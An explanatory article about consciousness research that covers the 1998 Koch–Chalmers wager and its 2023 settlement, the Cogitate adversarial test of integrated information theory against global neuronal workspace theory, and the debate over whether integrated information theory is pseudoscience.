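# The Koch–Chalmers bet, the Cogitate results and the letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience

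## What did Koch and Chalmers bet, and why did Koch concede?

In June 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. The neural correlate is the brain activity that reliably accompanies a conscious experience, such as seeing a face or feeling a pain. Koch conceded in June 2023, on a stage in New York. The same evening the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, presented results from a test of two rival theories of consciousness, integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Within three months 124 researchers had signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

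### The neural correlate and the hard problem

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, give the stricter definition of the correlate that researchers use: the smallest set of neuronal mechanisms that together suffice for a specific experience. "Suffice" means that the experience occurs whenever the mechanisms are at work. "Smallest" excludes anything the experience doesn't need, which is the difficult part in practice. When a volunteer sees a face and presses a button, some of the brain activity leads up to the experience and some is involved in deciding and pressing. Only the rest corresponds to seeing the face. Most studies rely on people's reports, so they tend to include too much in the correlate.

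Koch had worked on consciousness since the mid-1980s with Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Crick had traced heredity to a few properties of a small set of molecules. According to the journalist Per Snaprud in New Scientist (2018), he and Koch hoped to do something similar for consciousness by looking for its minimal signature in the brain, leaving aside what causes it. One early candidate was the synchronised firing of neurons at about 40 times a second. Crick was, if anything, more optimistic than Koch. In 1996 the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis described binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer is aware of only one at a time. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that this excited Crick so much that he expected neural correlates of consciousness to be found before the end of the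 century.

At a conference in Tucson in 1994, Chalmers argued that no purely physical process, including 40-hertz firing, could explain why perception comes with conscious sensation. He called this the hard problem, and the phrase stuck. He suggested that information might be a fundamental property of reality, in which case even a thermostat might be slightly conscious. Koch thought this was untestable. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, whose author was in Tucson, describes Koch confronting Chalmers at a cocktail reception and asking why he didn't just say that "the Holy Ghost comes down and makes you conscious".

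Researchers can look for a neural correlate of consciousness without solving the hard problem. The New York Times (2023) reported that Chalmers liked the idea of a neural correlate and doubted only that anyone would find one soon. He and Koch therefore bet on whether scientists would find one by a set date.

### The wager in Bremen

Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. They made the bet after midnight, over drinks at a bar in Bremen, Germany, after spending the day lecturing at a conference on neural correlates.

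By 2017 neither Koch nor Chalmers could remember the exact terms, but Snaprud still had the cassette of an interview he had recorded with Chalmers in Bremen a few hours after the bet. On the tape Chalmers describes the signature as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", and adds, "I think we said less than 10." The 10 seems to refer to the properties rather than the neurons. An intrinsic property would be a feature of the cell itself, such as its pattern of electrical firing or the genes that regulate its production of neurotransmitters. Chalmers also says that "it will be clear in 25 years".

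This is one party's recollection, hedged with "I think". But Koch did not dispute it when he received Snaprud's clip. He argued instead about what should count as an intrinsic property, which suggests that the wording matched his memory or was close enough.

The bet's terms were demanding because they required a special kind of cell, as the DNA model would suggest, and the simple candidates had a poor record. For a while, Crick and Koch favoured the claustrum, a thin sheet of tissue beneath the cortex. In a 2014 case, electrical stimulation of the claustrum left a woman staring blankly, seemingly unconscious, until the stimulation stopped. But another patient remained fully conscious after encephalitis had destroyed his claustrum.

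### Two theories about networks

In the meantime, researchers had turned from studying types of cells to studying networks of cells. GNWT and IIT are both theories about networks, though they have little else in common.

GNWT, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France, treats consciousness as the global availability of information. Many local circuits process sensory information unconsciously and in parallel, and most of it never reaches awareness. Information becomes conscious when it wins the competition for a "workspace", a network of neurons with long-range connections, which then broadcasts it across the brain. Dehaene calls the sudden surge of activity at that moment "ignition" and expects it roughly a quarter of a second after a picture appears. The workspace includes parts of the parietal and temporal lobes, but the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the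 brain, is central to it. The philosopher Ned Block has questioned whether the theory explains experience itself or only when information is available for reasoning, speech and bodily control.

Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin built IIT by starting with what he takes to be true of every experience: it exists for its subject, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified and it has definite borders. To account for those features, he argues, the parts of a physical system must causally constrain one another so that what the whole system does can't be reduced to what its parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures this irreducibility, and IIT equates it with the amount of consciousness. What an experience is like corresponds, piece by piece, to the structure of causes and effects within the system. Tononi and his colleagues expect Φ to peak in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex,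 because neurons there form densely connected grids. The cerebellum, by contrast, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but in modules that work largely independently, so its Φ is low, and people can lose it without much effect on their consciousness. The theory also implies that a grid of logic gates could be highly conscious, which many find hard to accept.

Koch had weakened his position in the bet by becoming one of IIT's best-known supporters. When the recovered terms arrived, Chalmers wrote to him that, because Koch was now championing IIT, the bet was "looking pretty good for me". Koch answered that the best estimate for the correlate was now the hot zone, and that the intrinsic properties they had spoken of would be the connectivity of the neurons there. Chalmers replied that phi belongs to a group of neurons, not to any particular neuron, and he doubted that the hot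 zone was a *small* set. Koch gave way on the main point, agreeing that some "magical" property inside particular neurons was unlikely, but he added that genes shape connectivity and so blur the line between intrinsic and extrinsic. I think this was close to a concession, five years before he formally conceded.

In a call with Snaprud soon afterwards, Koch said, "I agree, it's unlikely because the networks are so complex." He still had some hope, since a lot could happen in five years.

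### The evening in New York

By then Koch and Chalmers had both joined Cogitate, an attempt to test the two theories against each other. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which defenders of rival theories agree in advance on a test and on what each outcome would mean for their theories. Koch invited a dozen experts to the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2017 to plan the collaboration on IIT and GNWT, and Chalmers also came, to supply philosophical rigour. Researchers committed to neither theory then ran the experiments, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

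The first results were ready in time for the bet's deadline. On 23 June 2023, during its annual conference at New York University, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness put the results and the bet on one programme at the Skirball Theater. More than 800 people came according to The New York Times, and over 600 according to Snaprud's article on the quarrel that followed, *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*. Snaprud was on stage with Koch and Chalmers, and the organisers played a clip from his tape while the transcript scrolled across a giant screen.

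By then the argument was less about small sets of neurons than about whether the evidence was "clear". According to Scientific American, Koch needed clear evidence of a neural signature to win, and Chalmers said, "It's clear that things are not clear." Koch grimaced and agreed. He left the stage, came back with a case of wine and handed Chalmers a 1978 Madeira from it. He told the audience, "When you're young, you've got to believe things will be simple."

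Koch then offered a new bet, double or nothing, that a brain marker of consciousness would be found by 2048, when he will be 91 and Chalmers 82. Chalmers accepted with a handshake. "I hope I lose," he said, "but I suspect I'll win." A brain marker is a looser target than the one described on the tape, and a network might well qualify.

### What the concession rested on

Koch lost because the burden of proof was on him. When he protested in 2018 that nobody yet knew whether special neurons existed, Chalmers replied that "we don't know" wasn't good enough, because Koch needed an actual discovery by 2023. By then, there was none that the field agreed on.

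The failure to find a correlate by 2023 is very little evidence for or against Chalmers's view of the hard problem, because one could expect it whether or not he is right. If consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes in the brain, its correlate could still be too intricate to find in 25 years, which is roughly Koch's own explanation. If Chalmers is right that no physical process can explain why experience exists, there might still be a neat correlate, and someone might have found it by 2005. Chalmers himself told New Scientist that "there is a difference between finding a correlate and finding an explanation".

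It is less clear how much the Cogitate results influenced Koch's concession. According to a later report in Scientific American, the two men used the inconclusive findings to settle the bet. Neither theory's predictions fully held up, which made the lack of agreement obvious. But accounts differ on the order of events. According to Snaprud, Chalmers received his wine before Cogitate presented anything, while The New York Times reported that Koch carried it out at the end of the evening.

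More importantly, the experiment could hardly have won the bet for Koch. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), who include both Koch and Chalmers, state that they set out to challenge the two theories "rather than to discover the neural correlates of consciousness". Volunteers saw every picture clearly, so the experiment could not compare seen pictures with unseen ones, and activity that follows a picture need not be activity that goes with being aware of it. The researchers anticipate this objection and answer that clear pictures give strong signals, which makes it harder for a theory's defenders to explain away a failed prediction. That is a good answer for a test of theories, but it doesn't help someone looking for the correlate.

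In the earlier protocol, Melloni and colleagues did list the location of the correlate among the points on which the theories disagree, and they planned a second experiment in which some stimuli would go unnoticed. But the disagreement was about large regions, the front of the brain versus the back. The human data also lacked recordings from single neurons, which a search for "a small set of neurons" would presumably need. Even a sweeping victory for IIT would have faced Chalmers's 2018 objection that phi is a property of networks.

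### Whether to go on looking

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, did not see Koch's loss as a reason to stop looking for neural correlates. In *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (Nautilus, 2023), he granted that correlates alone would not explain how consciousness happens, and that no single set of experiments could decide between theories with such different assumptions and aims. He valued the gradual pressure that experiments put on theories. Every theory has to fit the data on where and when the brain carries information about what a person sees, and theorists who have committed themselves in advance cannot later claim to have expected whatever turned up. This matters because, as Seth noted, a survey of over 400 experiments found that the large majority supported the theory their authors preferred. He wrote that another 25 years "might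 just do the trick".

Seth disclosed that he had a stake in the method because he was involved in another adversarial collaboration. His argument for continuing is reasonable, but it gives no particular reason to expect success by 2048. He also assumes that researchers are looking for the right kind of thing.

Two members of Cogitate have since questioned that. Francis Fallon, a philosopher at St. John's University, and Michael Pitts, a psychologist at Reed College who helped to lead the project, published *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, in September 2026. They accept that the search has stalled, which others blame on shifting definitions, imprecise measurements or the gap between objective science and subjective experience. Fallon and Pitts instead suspect the common-sense intuition that waking life is a continuous "stream"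 of conscious representations. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, full of offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

If they are right, it could matter a great deal for the search. An experimenter who shows someone a picture for a second and a half, and looks for brain activity that lasts as long, is assuming that the experience lasts that long too. Without that assumption, it isn't obvious which activity should count as a match.

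Another difficulty is that awareness of an image does not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks it, according to a preprint covered that November in The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026). Activity that occurs without awareness is not sufficient for it by itself, so it cannot be the correlate. Koch is still working on the question. He and Tononi co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a plan to test IIT and GNWT in monkeys and mice.

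## What did the Cogitate experiment find, and did either theory win?

Neither theory won, although for one evening in June 2023 many people in the audience thought IIT had. Each theory passed some tests and failed at least one that its proponents had accepted as important before anyone saw the data.

### Why outsiders ran the test

By 2022 there was good evidence that the usual kind of experiment would never settle which theory was right. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron, Melloni and colleagues, 2022) collected 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. An experiment's methods alone were enough to predict which theory it would support. Most of the researchers had also applied a theory to their results afterwards instead of testing a prediction that the theory might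 fail. Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University, who worked on the study, told Medical Xpress (2022) that there seemed to be "a built-in confirmation bias" in how the field works. She added that the findings, taken together, implicated almost the entire brain, which fits none of the theories.

An experiment's method can favour one theory. According to Quanta Magazine, when volunteers have to report what they see, awareness tends to go along with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which fits GNWT. When researchers infer what volunteers see without asking, for example from eye movements, awareness tends to go along with activity at the back of the brain, which fits IIT. The recording technique also affects which theory the results favour. An honest researcher can therefore repeatedly choose experiments that favour the theory they already hold.

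Three of the study's four authors, Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, also led Cogitate. There they tried to keep each theory's supporters from collecting or analysing data, but the separation was not quite complete. Ferrante and colleagues list Melanie Boly, an IIT proponent at the University of Wisconsin, as leader of one of the three sites that recorded from electrodes inside the skull, though other people collected and analysed the recordings.

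### What the volunteers did

Cogitate recorded the brain activity of 256 people doing the same task, using one of three methods for each person. For 120 of them, researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, but is too slow to follow signals between neurons. For 102, they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is fast but less precise about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes are precise about both timing and location, but cover only the areas doctors needed to monitor.

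The main results come from fewer people than that. After excluding some recordings, the teams used about a third of the fMRI and MEG data to tune their methods, publicly registered the final versions, and then ran them on the remaining 73 fMRI and 65 MEG volunteers. There were too few patients with electrodes to split this way, and most analyses of their data used 28 to 31 patients.

The volunteers saw large, clear pictures one at a time, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds each. The pictures were faces, objects, letters and "false fonts", which look like letters but aren't. Each was shown from the front or turned to the left or right. Before each block of trials, the volunteers learned which two pictures to look for, and they pressed a button when either appeared. In some blocks the targets were a particular face and a particular object, so the volunteers had to check every face and object but could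 ignore the letters and false fonts. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, and they could ignore the faces and objects.

The researchers could therefore compare the brain's response to a face that mattered for the task with its response to a face that didn't. Activity that appears only in the first case is probably related to the task. They mostly relied on pictures that the volunteers could ignore. They had confirmed with a surprise memory test in a separate experiment that people consciously saw those pictures too. The direction and duration of a picture never mattered for the task.

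Tononi especially liked this design. Dehaene preferred the consortium's second experiment, in which people play a distracting video game and sometimes miss the pictures, because it gives a sharper contrast between seeing and not seeing.

### What each side committed itself to

The two sides registered opposing predictions on three questions. They also agreed which predictions were critical, meaning that a failure would count directly against the theory.

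| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Critical for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content:** where in the brain can researchers read what a person sees? | Best in the posterior cortex; adding prefrontal signals should not help | In the prefrontal cortex too, whatever the task | GNWT |
| **Duration:** what does the brain do while a picture stays in view? | Posterior activity carries the content for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after each | Both |
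| **Connectivity:** which areas work in synchrony? | Early visual areas and the areas for faces or objects, throughout the experience | The areas for faces or objects and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Both |

The content question was not critical for IIT because the theory is about information as it exists for the system itself, not how much an outside observer can extract with a scanner. According to GNWT, the brain stores the content in a silent form between the two ignitions, so an experience can be continuous even though the activity behind it comes in bursts.

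### Content

To find out what information a brain area holds, the researchers trained a computer program to tell faces from objects using recordings from that area, and tested it on recordings it had not seen. They trained it on recordings made while people viewed pictures that were irrelevant to their task and tested it on recordings for relevant pictures, and vice versa, so that it could not succeed by detecting activity related to the task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

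With the implanted electrodes, the program was right more than 95% of the time using signals from the posterior cortex, for roughly as long as the picture was on screen. Using prefrontal signals, it was right about 70% of the time, and only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. With fMRI, the figures were about 75% and 60%. These results fit both theories. GNWT predicted that the information would be in the prefrontal cortex regardless of the task, and it was.

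The results were different for the direction of a face, which the program would get right 33% of the time by guessing. With data from the posterior cortex, it was right about 95% of the time using electrodes, 75% using MEG and 45% using fMRI. It failed with electrode and fMRI data from the prefrontal cortex, and the electrode data were five to nine times more likely if the prefrontal cortex held no such information than if it did. Prefrontal MEG data gave 35%, just above chance, but that signal may have leaked from the back of the head. The researchers also found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which face or object a person was looking at.

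This is awkward for GNWT, because somebody who sees a face turned to the left is conscious of the direction as well as the face. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts whatever is conscious, it should broadcast the direction too. Weak recordings don't easily explain the missing direction, since the same recordings revealed the category. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only part of what people experience, such as abstract categories, which would mean changing its role in the theory. The agreed rules required GNWT to pass on both category and direction, and the consortium called the direction result inconclusive because the MEG signal was faint.

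Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve the program's accuracy and sometimes reduced it. IIT's proponents had predicted this, but it doesn't count against GNWT, because in that theory the prefrontal cortex passes information along without adding to it.

### Duration

Of 657 electrodes in the posterior cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, responded to any kind of picture. The other 13 were further forward, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and responded to particular kinds, mostly faces. The overall pattern of posterior activity also continued to distinguish faces from objects for as long as they were in view, so IIT passed this test.

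The pass was on lenient terms, though, because the rules required the pattern for only one of three features (category, identity or direction). Fewer than 4% of the posterior electrodes showed it, and of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only eight stayed active while the face remained on screen. Most of the others responded when it appeared and then stopped. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on screen, turned the same way, for another second. IIT's proponents have yet to explain how people go on seeing the direction. The MEG data fitted neither theory's account of duration.

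GNWT did worse. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 recorded a response when a picture appeared, but none of them also recorded the response GNWT predicted when it disappeared. A looser search, which was not part of the registered plan, found one electrode with both responses, but both came earlier than GNWT's proponents had predicted.

The researchers would probably have detected the second response if it had been of the kind they were looking for. The same statistical method found the start-and-end pattern in ten electrodes in visual cortex, and the prefrontal electrodes picked up the start of the same pictures. A picture's disappearance plainly changes what a person experiences, so according to GNWT something should have updated the workspace.

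### Connectivity

The registered measure of synchrony was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). Brain signals rise and fall in waves, and if two areas are communicating, one wave should keep a steady lag behind the other. For each trial the researchers measured this lag as an angle, θ. They then compared every possible pair among the N trials:

PPC = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

The sum runs over all pairs of trials j and k. If the lag is the same on every trial, each cosine is 1 and so is the PPC. If the lag varies at random, the cosines cancel out and the PPC is close to 0. The researchers compared, for example, trials with faces and trials with objects to check that any synchrony was related to what people were seeing.

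On this measure, neither theory's prediction held. IIT predicted synchrony at high frequencies, which are closely linked to the firing of neurons, for as long as a picture was in view. The researchers found only brief, early synchrony at low frequencies, and most of it arose because both areas were responding to the same picture. GNWT predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces or objects. The electrodes detected no such link at the right time, and MEG again detected only early, low-frequency synchrony.

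The researchers then tried a different measure, which tracks whether the *strength* of two signals rises and falls together. GNWT did better on this one. The areas that process faces and objects were linked to the prefrontal cortex at high frequencies and in the predicted time window. Their links to early visual areas were patchy and brief, contrary to IIT's prediction.

This calls for caution for two reasons. Nobody had committed to the second measure in advance, and the project was meant to stop people from choosing methods after the fact. The electrode placement also put IIT at a disadvantage to GNWT, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas and 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the MEG recordings, which did not depend on where surgeons had placed electrodes, showed no sustained high-frequency synchrony either. IIT's failure on the registered measure therefore looks fairly solid,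 though a better sample of the early visual areas could still overturn it.

### Green and red boxes

Melloni presented these results on the evening of Koch's concession in June 2023. According to Quanta Magazine, a chart marked each theory's successes in green and its failures in red. Both theories did well on content, with IIT ahead on the direction of objects. IIT did better on duration and GNWT on connectivity. Overall, IIT had more green, and the audience reacted as if it had won. The New York Times reported that when the moderator asked Melloni for her own view, she said that she came from a family of divorced parents, "and you love them both".

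The press was more careful than the audience, but some of the coverage still leaned towards IIT. Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023) opened by reporting that three neutral judges had given "a qualified victory" to those who place consciousness at the back of the brain, a wider group than IIT's supporters. Further down, it described the results as "surprisingly mixed". Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi, quoted more of the coverage that September in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. The Economist reported that anyone hoping for a definitive victory would be disappointed, "though IIT seemed to have won on points". The New York Times called the results mixed and named no winner.

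A count of green boxes was a poor guide to the results, because a success on a question that was not critical for IIT counted as much as a failure on one that was. The consortium was more even-handed in the preprint it posted that month, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness* (2023). It concluded that the results confirmed some predictions of both theories "while substantially challenging both".

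### The published paper

The consortium submitted its paper to Nature on the day of the event. The paper appeared on 30 April 2025 after several rounds of review, with its conclusion largely unchanged. Its new version of the chart has solid frames around the critical predictions, dotted frames around the rest, and extra colours for partial and inconclusive results. Ferrante and colleagues also explain that they learn more from a failed prediction than from a successful one, a principle they take from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

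IIT's main failure was the lack of sustained synchrony in the posterior cortex. According to IIT, both the activity and the connections of a network determine what it experiences, so it isn't enough for some posterior neurons to remain active. GNWT's main failure was the lack of ignition when a picture disappeared, and its second was the weak representation of direction and identity in the prefrontal cortex. The consortium declared no winner. "Both theories are incomplete," Oscar Ferrante of the University of Birmingham told Zimmer (2025) of The New York Times.

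Some accounts of the paper contain mistakes. Zimmer describes volunteers playing video games, which was not part of the published experiment. The philosopher Tim Bayne, in Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, writes that ignition was missing when the picture first appeared, but the prefrontal cortex did respond then, and the missing response was the one at the end.

The paper also gives a reason to discount IIT's lead in green boxes. Many other theories imply that the posterior cortex holds the content of experience, and some also imply that activity there lasts as long as the experience. IIT's successes on content and duration therefore support those theories too. The prediction of sustained synchrony, which is more distinctive of IIT, failed.

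## Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, was in the audience when the green and red boxes were shown. She told Snaprud that she was taken aback by the talk of one theory winning. She became angrier when reporters called IIT "leading", "dominant" or "well-established", and when most of them mentioned only two of the dozens of theories of consciousness. Her former mentor Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the Cogitate paper for Nature that July. According to Zimmer, Lau doubted that the project tested the theories "in a meaningful way". He posted his review online in August and then turned to a public protest.

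Ten researchers, including Lau, Peters and University College London's Stephen Fleming, drafted the 2023 letter, *The integrated information theory of consciousness as pseudoscience*, and 124 people signed it. The letter appeared on PsyArXiv, a psychology preprint repository, on 15 September according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, or 16 September according to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. The signatories included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Bernard Baars, whose global workspace theory led to GNWT. Some signatories had rival theories to defend, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

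The group, which calls itself IIT-Concerned, later voted to keep the word "pseudoscience" in a longer version of the letter, published in Nature Neuroscience as *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The word is gone from the title, but the charge is more precise. Klincewicz and colleagues argue that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle", which is a much stronger criticism than calling a theory false or hard to test.

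### Why nobody has calculated Φ for a brain

In IIT, Φ is the amount of consciousness. Nobody can measure Φ in a brain, so the obvious test of the theory, checking whether Φ rises and falls as it should, can't be done.

To find Φ, researchers would start with a set of units, such as neurons, and the probability of each next state given the present one. They would cut the set into parts in different ways and calculate how much more the present state of the whole reveals about its past and future than the separate parts do. The cut that loses the least information gives φₛ. They would then repeat this for every overlapping set, because IIT assigns consciousness only to the set with the highest φₛ. Φ is a further sum over the groups of units inside that set.

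The number of cuts soon becomes absurd. Take 300 units, about as many as there are neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and consider only cuts into two parts. Each unit can go on either side, which gives 2³⁰⁰ arrangements. Swapping the sides makes no difference, so half of those are duplicates, and one of the remainder puts every unit on the same side and cuts nothing:

number of cuts = 2³⁰⁰ / 2 − 1 = 2²⁹⁹ − 1 ≈ 10⁹⁰

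A computer that checked a billion billion cuts a second would need about 10⁷² seconds to check every way of cutting 300 neurons into two parts, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The current version, IIT 4.0, also requires checking cuts into three or more parts. A human brain has far more than 300 neurons.

By itself, this is a practical obstacle. Chemists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large molecule either, so they use approximations. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is undefined for brains, which would leave nothing definite to approximate.

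Their reason is that the formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present state. Suppose a researcher records each neuron every few milliseconds as firing or silent. What a neuron does next also depends on things this record omits, such as the effects of earlier input, so the recent past helps predict the future. The probability of the next state then varies with the history one assumes, and the formulas don't specify a history. IIT requires researchers to compare every possible way of dividing up space, time and the states of the units, and many of these divisions have the same problem. So far theorists have calculated Φ only for toy networks of on-off units.

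The signatories are therefore right that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, and faster computers would not help. But an undefined quantity is a gap in the mathematics, which theorists may be able to fill. Barrett and colleagues suggest rebuilding the formulas around the structure of a system at a single instant, or around continuous fields like those of physics. They take no position on whether a repair will work. The first option would give less weight to causal mechanisms, which are central to IIT.

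### Testable in principle?

Another objection, the unfolding argument, would apply even if Φ were perfectly well defined. Researchers learn what people are conscious of from what those people say and do. For any network whose units feed back on one another, an engineer could in principle build a second network in which signals only travel forwards and which gives the same response to every input over any fixed period. Under IIT, the first network can have a high Φ, but the second has a Φ of zero. Because the two would behave identically, no experiment on behaviour could show that IIT was right about which one is conscious. Adrien Doerig, who helped propose the argument, also co-wrote the 2025 commentary.

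The problem with the unfolding argument is that it also counts against most of IIT's rivals. GNWT, for example, claims that a workspace inside the system broadcasts information. The forward-only network could give the same answers as a person without having a workspace, so its answers wouldn't reveal whether it had one. In practice, researchers test theories on people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and extend the results to other systems with less confidence. They can test IIT the same way.

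IIT can also be tested without Φ. One of its more impressive results is an account of why visual experience seems spread out in space. In a grid of units connected to their neighbours, splitting a block of adjacent units in two always cuts a connection, whereas a scattered set can be split without cutting any. Only the adjacent blocks count in the theory, and they overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in the visual field. IIT has a similar account of the flow of time, based on a chain of units connected in one direction. According to Barrett and colleagues, no other major theory has an account of either. Experimenters can use the matching pattern to decide what kind of wiring to look for, though it doesn't establish that the grid produces the experience.

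### Conscious logic gates

The signatories' most striking example is a grid of switched-off logic gates, which is conscious according to IIT, possibly more so than a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a version of this objection in 2014. Inactive units count in IIT because a unit being off also constrains what can happen next. The grid's Φ therefore rises without limit as the grid grows, even though it does nothing. Tononi accepted this consequence of his theory.

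Barrett and colleagues give a gentler answer, proposing to describe consciousness along several dimensions, such as its average Φ over time and how varied and complex its contents are. An inactive grid would score highly only on average Φ. When first assembled, it would have one experience, of empty space with no sense of time, and nothing further would happen. They conclude that IIT does not attribute substantial consciousness to such a grid, however large.

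This answer makes the example less damaging to IIT, but it requires Φ to mean something less simple than the quantity of consciousness, which is how IIT defines it. The grid also still has an experience, which many people will find just as hard to believe.

Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT also divides all of space and time into conscious patches, most of them so slight that Tononi calls them "ontological dust". They don't think this refutes the theory, since every account of consciousness seems implausible in some respect, and they suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness" to avoid alarm about the moral status of ordinary matter.

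Implausibility is a fair reason to doubt a theory, but it does not make the theory pseudoscience. The signatories' charge also requires that nobody could ever check whether the grid is conscious. That seems right, but it applies equally to the confident view that the grid is not conscious.

### Axioms that change

IIT's proponents derive the theory from axioms about experience that they consider irrefutable. The signatories object that irrefutable axioms should not change from one version of the theory to the next, as these have. In the late 1990s, Tononi and Gerald Edelman started from two properties of experience, that it is unified and that each experience is one of a vast number of possible ones. IIT 4.0 starts from six axioms, counting the axiom that experience exists.

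A reasonable defense of the changes is that an experience may be undeniable while a theorist's description of it still needs work. But descriptions that need work are fallible, so "irrefutable" is the wrong word for them. The weakest is probably exclusion, the axiom that an experience has definite borders, with no larger or smaller experience alongside it. Barrett and colleagues find it reasonable but not obvious from introspection. It also oddly implies that whether a piece of brain is conscious depends partly on what surrounds it, because a larger overlapping set with a higher φₛ would take its place.

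Barrett and colleagues also say it remains to be proved that IIT's six axioms lead to its formulas and no others, so even someone who accepted all the axioms would have reason to question the formulas. This is a serious gap in the argument for IIT, but a theory whose authors keep revising it in response to criticism does not look much like pseudoscience.

### Does brain complexity support IIT?

Supporters of integrated information theory often point to a method that seems to measure consciousness. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays local and looks much the same at every electrode. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) turns this difference into a number, and doctors have used it to assess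 patients with brain injuries.

The signatories answer that these studies were inspired by IIT but do not test it. This is largely right, and Barrett and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to IIT, agree on the main point. PCI captures at most two of the six axioms, unity and specificity. A weaker theory that merely linked consciousness with complex brain activity would predict the same results, and arguably GNWT would too.

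PCI does not approximate Φ either, although some of IIT's proponents have spoken of approximations. Barrett and colleagues compare such measures to gross domestic product, which is informative about a country's standard of living but does not approximate it, because no formula connects the two. When researchers tried several stand-ins for Φ on simple simulated systems, the measures often moved in opposite directions. Still, Barrett and colleagues note that it is hard to imagine anyone inventing PCI without some version of IIT. IIT has contributed to science by leading people to a useful clinical tool, whether or not that tool supports the theory.

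### Promotion and its consequences

Much of the anger was about IIT's reputation. Lau told Snaprud that the problem had been building for a decade, and he blamed how the field is funded more than any one person. Public agencies have spent little on consciousness research, so researchers depend on private foundations such as Templeton and Tiny Blue Dot, where Koch is chief scientist. In Lau's view, researchers therefore seek press coverage, the press exaggerates, and funders back the theories they have read about.

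Whether IIT deserves to be called "leading" depends on what the word means. Tim Bayne, who has criticised the theory, wrote in an article reprinted by Medical Xpress (2023) that there is "little doubt" that it is a leading theory. Anil Seth reported in Nautilus that nearly half the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference thought it definitely or probably promising. These are good reasons to call IIT prominent, but they are not evidence that it is well supported, and a newspaper reader could easily take "leading" to mean both. The signatories also complained that Cogitate had tested only side predictions, so that a good result could not make IIT well established.

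The letter's signatories warned that if IIT were proven, or if the public believed it had been, this would affect the treatment of coma patients and debates about AI, stem cells, testing on animals and organoids (small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells), and abortion. That is a reason for journalists and scientists to be careful, but it doesn't affect whether IIT is science. If someone did prove the theory, it should affect those debates. IIT's practical influence on patients has so far come through PCI, which doctors can judge by how well it identifies conscious patients, without accepting any claim about Φ.

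### A theory that starts from consciousness

IIT's proponents reject the charge in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that most researchers start from what brains do and hope to arrive at experience, while IIT starts from experience and accounts for it "in objective, testable terms". They cite decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work. The 22 authors include Koch and Marcello Massimini, who led some of the early magnetic-pulse studies.

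Tononi and his colleagues argue that the hostility reveals a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if it performs the right computations, whatever it is made of. According to IIT, consciousness depends on physical causal structure rather than computation, so two machines could run the same program and only one of them be conscious. To a functionalist, it seems that no evidence could bear on such a theory. Tononi and his colleagues think functionalists are studying behaviour and mistaking it for consciousness. Their tone was no milder than that of the letter, which they said had "much fervor and little fact".

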